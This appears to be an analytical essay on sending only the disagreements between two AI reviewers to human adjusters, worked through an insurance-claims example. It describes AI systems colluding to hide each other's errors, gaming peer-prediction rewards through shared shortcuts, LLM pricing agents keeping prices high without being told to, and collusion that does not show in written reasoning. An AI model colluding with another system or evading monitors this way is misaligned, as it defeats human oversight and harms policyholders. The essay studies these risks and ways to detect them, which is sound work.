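Blockchain designers call this the verifier's dilemma. In their networks, computers that do not trust one another check one another's calculations. Checking is a waste of money if nobody cheats, but once the checking stops, cheating becomes profitable. *It Takes Two* (2024) states as a theorem that no reward scheme has a stable outcome in which the party doing the work and the party checking it are both always honest. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) explains why. However large the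 fixed reward for catching a cheat, the expected reward does not cover the cost of checking if cheating is rare enough.

The theorem is about deliberate cheating, which can fall to zero. System A will presumably always make some accidental mistakes, so a large enough reward for finding them would give B a reason to check. At an error rate of 1%, the reward would have to be more than $83 per error. Hiring more checkers would not help, because each would have the same reason to approve without looking. *Flow* (2019), the design of one such network, makes this point and instead requires cryptographic evidence that a checker has done the work. An insurer could ask B to quote the line of the invoice that decided the case, though a language model can quote a line without having used it to decide.

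It is hard to tell from a critic's output whether the critic lacked effort or ability. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment usually accepted a wrong solution's approach without testing it. That looks like a lack of effort, but the critics may have been unable to think of another approach.

### Planting known errors

The insurer can restore B's incentive to check A's answers by planting errors. It takes claims whose correct outcome it knows, attributes a wrong answer to A on each, and mixes them with the real ones. If B cannot tell which claims are planted, it has to check every claim to earn the rewards.

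In the example, a $10 reward covers the cost of checking only if at least 8.3% of the answers are wrong. Because A gets only 5% wrong, the insurer has to add about 364 planted errors to the 10,000 real claims. B then finds 300 of the 500 real errors and 218 of the planted ones, and the insurer pays about $5,180 in rewards, including $2,180 for planted errors. Real errors fall from 500 to 200.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a network that plants far fewer errors, about one in every thousand tasks, and pays a jackpot for finding one. The jackpot has to be about a thousand times a fair payment for one check, or more if checkers sometimes miss the planted error. For the insurer's $0.50 check, which finds 60% of errors, the jackpot would be about $833. Rewards for finding real errors can be small, so the motive to check no longer depends on how accurate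 A is.

The insurer could also have raised the reward for real errors to $16.67, and all three schemes cost roughly $5,000 per 10,000 claims because the vendor has to recover $0.50 a claim. With planted errors, though, the insurer knows the right answer in advance, so it can pay for those objections without having an adjuster review them and can see how many planted errors B misses. If B misses 40% of them, it probably misses a similar share of the real errors, provided that the two kinds are equally hard to find.

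That condition is difficult to meet. The insurer has to write errors that resemble A's real mistakes and make sure that a planted "pay" never leads to a payment. If the planted errors have a recognisable style, B can learn to look for that style and ignore everything else. The insurer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a high score is little evidence that B would catch a mistake that nobody at the company knows to look for.

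### Paying two systems to agree

If both systems answer separately and there is no ground truth, the insurer might reward them for giving the same answer. Economists call designing such rewards peer prediction. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues describe its long-standing weakness, which is that both parties may settle on an uninformative answer.

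Suppose 80% of claims deserve payment, each system that reads the file is right on 90% of valid claims and 90% of invalid ones, and their errors are independent. Two systems that read every file match on 82% of claims. If both return "pay" without reading anything, they match on 100% and avoid the effort of reading, while the insurer pays for reviews that never took place. Neither system gains by reading alone, since it would match a partner that always returns "pay" on only 74% of claims.

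A better scheme, due to Dasgupta and Ghosh, subtracts a penalty for matching on unrelated claims. The insurer compares the two answers to the same claim, then compares A's answer to one claim with B's answer to another:

score = match rate on the same claim − match rate on different claims

Two systems that always return "pay" score 1 − 1 = 0. Two that read the files score 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.205, because their answers depend on the claim. A system that stops reading while its partner continues also scores 0. A payment of more than $2.44 per point covers the $0.50 cost of reading. Shnayder and colleagues extend the idea to more than two possible answers and prove that, under their assumptions, no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting.

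Unlike a reward for catching errors, this reward gives B more reason to read as A improves. If A is always right, B's score rises from 0.205 to 0.256. But B has less reason to read when one answer is very rare. If only 1% of claims deserved refusal and both systems were right 99% of the time, the score would be about 0.02. *It Takes Two* reports a related problem with some earlier peer-prediction rules, which fail when cheating becomes extremely rare.

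According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as honest reporting. Both systems could always report the opposite of what they find, for example, though an insurer would notice this within a day. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which people did not always tell the truth under such schemes, but nobody had explained to them why honesty would pay.

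A shared shortcut is more worrying for AI systems. If 70% of claims are under $5,000 and both systems pay only those, their decisions always match on the same claim and match 58% of the time on two different claims. Their score is the difference, 0.42, which is twice what they would get by reading the files. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes a system that makes no effort learns nothing about the claim. Two language models with similar training could easily settle on the same shortcut, so peer prediction is a poor safeguard when the two systems resemble each other.

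### Silence that pays both systems

Collusion requires a reward that both systems lose if they report each other's errors. Suppose the insurer's two systems check each other's work in batches. Each earns a fee of 3 per batch, gains 2 if it exposes the other's errors, and loses 4 if the other exposes its own. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B stays silent | B objects |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
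| A objects | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

If the two systems meet only once, each does better by objecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore object and each receives a payoff of 1, although each would have received 3 if both had stayed silent.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each system stays silent until the other objects, and from then on always objects. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of the next batch's payoff relative to the current one. Permanent silence is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A system that objects now gets 5, then 1 in every later batch, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Silence is worth at least as much when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives:

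δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

When δ is 0.9, staying silent is worth 30 and objecting is worth 14. The systems can collude this way without exchanging messages, but each has to find out whether the other objected and respond in later batches.

The calculation shows that silence can last once both systems adopt it. Two systems that always object are also in equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which outcome a real pair will reach.

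The discount factor can also represent the chance that the same two systems meet again. If the insurer draws partners at random from a large pool, so that a pair has only a 40% chance of sharing another batch, the threat of retaliation is too weak to sustain silence. Random pairing fails to prevent collusion if every system in the pool is a copy of one model that habitually stays silent.

### Why zero-sum scoring helps, and when it fails

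The silent pair earns 6 in total, more than it can earn any other way. Zero-sum scoring, which debate also uses, removes this surplus by giving one system what the other loses. If an exposed error moves 4 points from one system to the other, a lone objector gets 7 and its partner gets −1. When both object, the transfers cancel and each keeps its fee of 3, the same as for silence. Retaliation therefore leaves neither system worse off than silence did, and the condition for lasting silence becomes δ ≥ (7 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3) = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can meet.

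The argument assumes that the score is the systems' only incentive. If the effort of finding and writing up an objection is equivalent to losing 1 point, each system nets 2 when both object, and a lone objector nets 6. Mutual silence, which gives each system 3, is then better for both than mutual objection, and it can last if δ is at least (6 − 3) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75. A manager who rewards both vendors for a short review queue creates the same problem, as does a repair firm that offers both a commission on every approved claim.

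If the two systems are copies of one model, each may predict that the other will make the same choice. Silence is then the better choice even if they never meet again, because mutual silence scores 3 and mutual objection scores 2. A developer could also mistakenly train the copies on their combined score. Under zero-sum scoring that total never changes, so training would give no signal in favour of objecting.

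### A supervisor with something to gain

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses collusion through side payments. An owner (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) to make parts and an engineer to supervise. Some of the parts are faulty, and the owner cannot judge them, so the engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults. In the insurer's case, system A corresponds to the worker and critic B to the engineer.

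An owner who can see every payment can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and cutting the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults. But suppose the worker loses $10 for each reported fault and can pay the engineer in secret. Both are then better off if the worker pays the engineer between $0 and $10 to leave out each fault, so the faults go unreported.

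If the engineer is paid $10 per reported fault, the worker can no longer offer enough, but the two can still make a deal before the work begins. The engineer agrees to hand back whatever the worker loses, the worker takes less care, and they share the benefit. Because they can redivide their pay in private, only the total affects their behaviour. In Tirole's example, the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor at all. This is an extreme case, in which the owner learns nothing about quality from anyone else. If the owner sees a later result that depends on quality, such as returned parts, it can tie the engineer's pay to that. An insurer could use successful appeals or the results of random audits.

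In Tirole's better-known 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it. Supervision remains useful, but it costs more than an honest supervisor's wage.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the 1986 model to a supervisor whom the agent pays to stop looking, rather than to misreport what it finds. They find that the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. An insurer whose critic can check a claim for a fraction of a cent should therefore worry more about the critic withholding what it finds than about it not checking.

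Side payments between AI systems need not involve money. Tirole expects most hidden transfers between people to be non-monetary, and cites a study of the French tobacco monopoly in which foremen usually sided with their workers and told management little. Two systems that take turns as author and critic could agree to keep quiet about flaws in each other's work, as in the repeated game. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate officials between posts.

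### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The best experimental evidence that algorithms can collude without being told to comes from pricing. Two sellers are in much the same position as the two silent reviewers. Both sellers profit if prices stay high, but each could earn more for a while by undercutting the other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error how much each action earns in each situation. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices for similar products, and each could use only the two prices from the previous round. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, with a discount factor of 0.95. The programs' profits ended between 70% and 90% on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and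 100% is what two sellers would earn acting as one monopolist.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases the price cut lost money overall. When future profits counted for little (a discount factor of 0.35), the profit measure fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for most of what remained. Both results would be expected if the threat of retaliation kept prices up. With more sellers, the profit measure fell only to 64% with three and 56% with four.

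The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel made this a central objection in *Artificial Collusion* (2022). The version published in *Management Science* in 2026 concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals, and notes that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had already conceded in 2020 that the timescale was an open issue, though they noted that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

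Language models largely remove the objection about speed because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. They tested two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the set that merely repeated the importance of profit brought total profits close to a monopolist's. The result also held with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

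To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so such notes can affect behaviour. They are probably only part of the explanation, since 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of run.

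Language models can also collude by dividing up a market, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several products to sell. Two reviewers could similarly each leave certain kinds of claim to the other.

### How easily the collusion breaks

Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs per condition. A "patient" agent had instructions to value future profits.

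| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with access to the rival's past prices, one without | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one with a model less than half the size | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8%, never stable |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

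A smaller partner made almost no difference to the final price, whereas a partner built on a different principle prevented stable collusion. This fits the earlier evidence that switching to another vendor's language model for the second system is less of a change than it seems. But "fragile" may be too strong, because three sellers reached a higher price than two, at 36% above the competitive level. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents reached 57%, and withholding price data from one of them reduced this only to 42%. A plain instruction to avoid collusion worked much better and brought prices below the competitive level.

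Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every round still kept prices high. Agents that updated their pricing every 25 rounds from a summary of their own results gradually lowered prices to nearly the lowest available. In a separate set of tests, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. Each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

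Reading the agents' reasoning may not be enough to detect collusion. Bichler and colleagues cite a study in which models reached collusive outcomes that did not show in their written reasoning.

### From prices to claims

None of these experiments involved reviewing cases, which is only partly similar to setting prices. A seller learns its profit at once and can retaliate in any round by cutting its price, whereas a reviewer can retaliate only when its partner has made an error worth reporting, and may wait days for an adjuster's decision. Claims also differ from one another, so a system would have trouble telling retaliation from an honest objection.

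Collusion of this kind is unlikely in the simplest form of disagreement-only escalation. Each system answers separately, has no record of earlier claims, and never learns how its partner answered, so it cannot retaliate. The risk is greater for long-running agents that keep notes on each other's objections, and for systems that a developer trains together on the outcomes of many claims. The objection about 850,000 rounds is weaker for systems trained together, because a developer can simulate that many claims during training.

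The insurer also has an advantage over a competition authority. A seller that writes its agent's instructions profits from high prices and has little reason to forbid collusion. An insurer usually loses money when its reviewers miss errors, so it has a strong reason to tell them to report what they find and to hide their objections from each other. This incentive changes when the two systems belong to different companies that both gain from leaving a claim unchallenged.

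An insurer that cannot hide the objections could adapt Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut. It would take a batch in which B had raised no objections, insert a valid one in B's name, and count A's objections to B's work over the next few hundred claims. If A had also been leaving B's errors unchallenged, a sudden rise in its objections followed by a gradual return to none would be hard to explain as lack of effort.

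## How humans decide the disputed cases

Most of the calculations so far assume a reviewer who is always right. Real adjusters make mistakes, and they probably make more of them on disputed claims, which tend to be the hard ones. Let h be the share of disputes that the human decides wrongly. For yes/no cases:

remaining errors = false agreements + h × disputes

In the insurer's example of 10,000 claims with a ρ of 0.3, the systems share 324 errors and disagree on 1,152 claims. If h is 20%, the adjusters decide about 230 disputes wrongly, which brings the total to about 554 errors. System B, the more accurate of the two, would make 800 errors alone. But if h is above about 41%, the insurer would make fewer errors by using B alone.

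That threshold is B's own error rate on the disputes, since B is wrong on 476 of the 1,152. An adjuster who always sided with B, without opening a file, would have exactly that h. Adjusters are worth their wages only if they beat this shortcut, and the more the systems' errors overlap, the harder it is to beat:

| ρ | False agreements | Disputes | Errors left if h is 20% | h above which B alone does better |
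|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1,640 | 408 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 324 | 1,152 | 554 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 568 | 664 | 701 | 35% |
| 0.88 (maximum) | 800 | 200 | 840 | 0% |

In the bottom row, B is right in every dispute, so a human can only add errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" only when people and AI do better together than either does alone, and treats it as the most demanding standard for human oversight. Sending only the disagreements to a human has to meet that standard to be worth paying for.

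The shortcut is also hard to beat when one system is much better than the other. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two AI graders, JEV and GPT-6, on the JudgeBench test. A person adjudicated 69 of their disagreements, siding with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. If that person was right, an adjudicator would need an h below about 17% to improve on GPT-6 alone.

### How often people are wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about a technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, and a person decided which statement was true. In the main debate experiment, the judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did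 not improve.

An accuracy of 57.6% means h is about 42%. With adjusters this accurate, the insurer would still have about 812 errors, slightly more than B makes alone. The percentages imply that the experiment had only 92 judges, so the true h could be anywhere from about a third to a half.

Trained adjusters should do better than the participants, who were members of the public judging unfamiliar subjects. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. The participants had only the arguments to judge from, whereas an adjuster can phone the plumber. An insurer would probably get closest to the 42% on disputes that its staff cannot check for themselves.

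Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. That would leave the insurer with about 724 errors, but several adjusters would have to read each claim. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. In a larger pool of judges with an overall accuracy of 61.3%, the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, which implies that the others were right about 56% of the time. An insurer could ask adjusters how sure they are and give the claims they are unsure about to a second person.

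Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (possibly by chance), and the small open model Gemma's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title refers to improvement rather than final accuracy. The five commercial models, when not instructed to hold particular beliefs, finished between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges, presumably because many of the facts were in their training data.

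In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used the records of 45,602 women to pair the original human reading of each mammogram with a reading by Google's AI. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated. At one of the two screening centres, they arbitrated only the 2,158 cases on which the human and the AI disagreed. The centre's published rates imply that the specialists decided between 17% and 25% of these cases wrongly, if recalling a woman who had no cancer during the follow-up counts as an error.

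A specialist who dismissed every dispute unread would have had an error rate h of at most 11% by the same count, because so few of the disputes involved cancer. A single error rate is therefore a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For the same reason, an insurer should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

Across both centres, arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms but also cancelled about 117 correct recalls. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 88.2% to 96.8%, while the share of cancers caught fell from 65.4% to 49.2%. That share is low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months after screening. The specialists overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, and in 80 of these the cancer was found only after the screening round. They had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place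 in 36 of the 84 cases where the location was known.

Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged about a third of these later cancers, compared with about one in seven for two human readers. After arbitration, the share fell to about 8% for the human and AI, and about 6% for the two humans. The AI had flagged signs that people tend to miss, but people then decided whether those flags were right. Coverage can therefore overstate the benefit of a very different second system, because an adjudicator may not recognise the errors it exposes.

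Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

Some disputes may have no clear answer. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges and a human grader disagreed on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model regraded 40 of these without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the human on 22 and the panel on 18. An insurer that tries to measure h by having a senior adjuster redo the adjudications could easily get a similar split.

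### When both answers are wrong

When a dispute is not a yes/no question, both answers can be wrong, and an adjuster who sees them side by side may simply choose the better one.

In the earlier example with five claim categories, both systems were wrong on 324 claims but gave the same wrong answer on only 81, so the other 243 went to a human adjuster. If adjusters always choose one of the two systems' answers, all 243 stay wrong. An h of 20% on the remaining disputes adds 230 errors, for a total of 81 + 243 + 230 = 554, the same as with yes/no answers. Adjusters see more of the errors when there are more categories, but they can correct the additional ones only if they are willing to reject both answers.

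In the ImageNet test, both networks were wrong on about 41% of the photographs they disagreed on. Fridman and colleagues assumed a perfect reviewer, which reduced the error rate to 10.7%. A reviewer who always picked the better of the two labels, but never supplied a third, would have reduced it only to 20.2%.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one of the two statements was always true, so it could not test how people decide when both are false. The nearest evidence comes from a study of readers who saw one earlier answer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave radiologists mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already assessed. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second also missed it in 32 of 52 readings. When the first had raised a false alarm, the second kept it in 201 of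 394. The second readers always saw the first reader's result and might have made some of the same errors without it, so the figures do not isolate its influence.

Sossavi and colleagues randomised whether second readers were told who had made the marks. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they were told, compared with 13.6% when they were not. The way an answer is presented therefore affects how critically people review it. An insurer could have adjusters write down their own decision before seeing the systems' answers, which takes longer, or at least add a "neither" option to the form.

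### What the disputes cannot measure

Even perfect adjudications are a poor measure of the systems' accuracy. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test and their selection depends on the result of the test being studied. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, doctors usually verify positive results more often than negative ones. If researchers then leave out the unverified patients, they overestimate how well the test detects disease.

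Disagreement-only escalation creates the same bias. Investigators have evaluated new medical tests by checking only the disagreements, a practice called discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using it to estimate accuracy. Its guidance works through an example of 220 people who take a new test and an older one:

| New test | Older test | People | Ill | Well | Truth known after checking only the disputes? |
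|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 | No |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 | No |

The tests disagree on nine people, and the new test is right about eight of them. An investigator who assumed the agreed results were correct would conclude that the new test misses one ill person in 46. It actually misses seven in 51, because both tests missed six of the ill people.

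The difference between the two tests' error totals can be calculated from the disputes alone, because shared errors cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. The older test makes seven more errors than the new one. But the totals themselves can't be calculated this way, since totals of 8 and 1 could produce the same disputes as the true totals of 15 and 8. The insurer has the same problem. On the disputed claims alone, A is right 41% of the time and B 59%. If the insurer counts every agreed claim as correct, their overall accuracy appears to be 93.2% and 95.2%, although the true figures are 90% and 92%.

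*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against retesting only the discrepant results, but the practice persists. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, an October 2026 evaluation, retested only discrepant results and reported that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, another evaluation from the same month, a third test agreed with the new one on 55 of 86 discrepancies, but the investigators did not change any results on that basis.

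*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 research papers by subject and reran samples with a model from another company. One author then labelled all 131 disagreements and matched the study's own model on 96, or 73%. According to the paper, such shares "are not estimates of accuracy over the corpus", and the check does not cover papers on which both models were wrong. The models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers, so nearly all of the first sorting step depends on agreements that no one checked.

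Adjusters who work only on disputes learn from the same skewed sample. They see A fail on 59% of their claims and B on 41%, so they may come to distrust both systems or gradually start siding with B. They also stop seeing routine claims, which probably makes it harder to notice an odd one. If both systems treat corrosion as harmless, a claim that should be refused for corrosion will not reach an adjuster because of it, so adjusters have no chance to discover the mistake.

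### Training the systems on the adjudications

The adjudications are an obvious source of training data, but as the earlier debugging example showed, learning from them can remove the mistakes that only one system makes and leave the shared ones in place. Mistaken adjudications add more shared mistakes. Suppose both systems memorized every adjudication and then received the same 10,000 claims again. They would agree on every claim, but with an h of 20%, both would be wrong on 554 of them, the original 324 plus 230 learned from the adjusters' mistakes. With no disputes left, the insurer might well think the systems had become more accurate than they were.

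The FDA makes a similar point about medical tests. If investigators replace the older test's result with the resolver's whenever the older and newer tests differ, apparent agreement between the two tests can only rise, even if the resolver is a coin flip. A fall in the number of disputes is therefore not evidence that the adjudications or the systems are good.

The argument for training on disputed cases comes from active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that a person labels. In query by committee, which is similar to the co-testing method described earlier, several models vote on each unlabelled example and a person labels those on which they disagree most. In the ideal version, each committee is a new random sample of all the rules that fit the labels so far. If those labels don't settle how to classify an example, some committee will eventually disagree on it, so a shared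 error is unlikely to last.

The insurer has two particular products rather than a random sample of all possible ones, so if both treat corrosion as harmless, repeating the vote will not produce a disagreement. Yin, Su and Li (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that active learning research also usually assumes the labels are reliable, although people who label data with AI help may put little effort into it.

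Training on disputes can still reduce shared errors if a system applies what it learns to other cases. Suppose adjusters correct A on several claims where corrosion indicated a slow leak. A may then start to refuse similar claims that both systems used to pay. If B has not learned the same lesson, those claims become disputes and reach a human. This is a reason to retrain one system at a time.

Research on training debaters gives some support to both views. Carro and colleagues cite work which found that such training made judges more accurate, and a 2026 study which found that it made models less likely to game their reward. In another study, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An insurer's systems could similarly learn what its adjusters tend to accept. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, none of these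 studies measured how many errors two systems share, so the effect on false agreements is still an open question.

### Keeping reviewers careful

The value of h depends partly on how much effort adjusters make. Like the AI critic's vendor in the earlier example, they have less reason to check when mistakes are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI improves, an employer has to pay a reviewer more and more to work carefully, and may reasonably decide to do without the reviewer or prefer a less reliable AI.

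Yin and colleagues generalise the result. In a simple version of their model, an AI answer is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which catches that share of the errors and costs the reviewer e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct final answer, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate R × p and costs e, so the reviewer chooses:

e = R × p

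For reviewers to catch half of the errors, the employer must set R at 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and 50 when it is wrong on 1%. Yin and colleagues prove that even under more elaborate pay schemes, if they depend only on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

Reviewing only the disputes eases this considerably. If adjusters reviewed B's answers on all 10,000 claims, p would be 8% and R would have to be 6.25. B is wrong on 41% of the disputes, so an R of about 1.2 is enough for the same effort, and h is about 21%. According to Wharton's account of Bastani and Cachon's work, oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail, and disagreement is one sign of likely failure.

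The advantage shrinks if one answer is nearly always right, because reviewers could then do well by giving it out of habit. A reviewer who always sided with GPT-6 in its disputes with JEV would have matched the human's decision at least 83% of the time, and one who dismissed every dispute at the first screening centre would have been right about nine times in ten.

The model also assumes that people respond only to pay, but they may become careless without thinking about pay at all. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

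Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they get right. The insurer could do much the same with an AI critic. If 5% of tasks are planted, a bonus of 10 leads reviewers to make half effort, however accurate the AI is. In a queue of disputes, the planted claims should include some on which B is wrong and, if there are more than two possible answers, some on which both systems are wrong.

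None of this makes the agreed claims easier to review. Only 3.7% of them are wrong, so in the same model R would have to be nearly 14, more than eleven times the figure for disputed claims. A reviewer who picks agreed claims at random will read about 27 for each one that contains an error.

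## Insurance claims handled by AI on both sides

The insurer runs both systems in the homeowner's example. In American health insurance, the hospital also has AI, which helps write the bill that the insurer's AI examines. The two sides have opposite interests, so the hospital has a reason to object to a denial that loses it money, and the insurer has a reason to object to a padded bill. These objections expose many errors, but probably few that harm only a third party.

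### What each side uses AI for

In prior authorization, health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it, and in claims review they decide afterwards whether to pay and how much. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, which found that 84% of the companies used AI or machine learning for tasks such as these. The AI typically sorts requests by difficulty and helps staff compare them with the insurer's medical policies.

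Hospitals and doctors use AI to produce the documents that insurers examine. "Ambient scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, and coding tools search notes and test results for diagnoses to bill. Other tools fill in authorization forms, explain why a treatment is necessary and write appeals. Patients can also get AI help with their own appeals, sometimes for free.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology executives, investors and federal officials. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges increase the number of messages about a single request. Each round of a prior authorization costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. AI may make each round cheaper, but the institute found no evidence yet that it lowers the average cost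 of a claim once the price of the AI is included.

### One request from submission to appeal

Suppose a doctor wants 18 sessions of physical therapy for a patient in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for older people, but the insurer's guideline supports 12.

1. An AI scribe drafts the note of the visit, and another tool turns it into a request for 18 sessions.
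2. The insurer's system compares the request with the guideline. If the two had matched, it could have approved the request without anyone reading the file.
3. Because they differ, a health professional at the insurer has to review the case before the insurer can refuse any sessions as medically unnecessary. The reviewer allows 12.
4. The doctor or the patient can appeal, perhaps with a letter that AI has drafted. The insurer then reconsiders its decision.
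5. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

If nobody appeals at step 4, the case ends and the patient gets 12 sessions. In the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the independent review at step 5 isn't automatic either, so the patient has to ask for it.

### How far the comparison holds

No documented system seems to compare the hospital's AI with the insurer's and send human reviewers only the cases on which the two disagree. Insurance is therefore an analogy for this kind of review rather than an example of it.

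A Medicare pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, comes fairly close to having people review only the disagreements. Technology companies use AI to judge requests for a short list of outpatient services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. A participant quoted by HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, says the AI can give "an immediate 'yes'" and a doctor or nurse reviews the rest. Every request asks for approval, so any other answer from the AI is a disagreement, and a person reviews it. But the request may come from a doctor who faxes it in without using AI.

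The comparison with insurance claims works best for approvals. When the insurer's system grants a request from the hospital's system, a person may never read the file, so an error that both systems accept can go unnoticed. The two systems are far from independent, because the insurer's system relies on the hospital's account of the patient. If a scribe records a symptom that the patient never mentioned, both systems will probably accept it.

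Denials fit this arrangement less well, because not every dispute reaches a human. An AI's denial stands unless someone objects or the law requires a person to make the decision. If someone does object, the first person to reconsider the denial works for the insurer.

Newer products are meant to prevent disagreements. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, is developing a system that checks a request against the insurer's policy during the patient's visit. The insurer Highmark and the scribe company Abridge are jointly developing another. The doctor in the example would learn that 12 sessions could be approved immediately and what a request for more would require. Optum reports that in a pilot of a related product with the Cleveland Clinic, appeals fell by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%.

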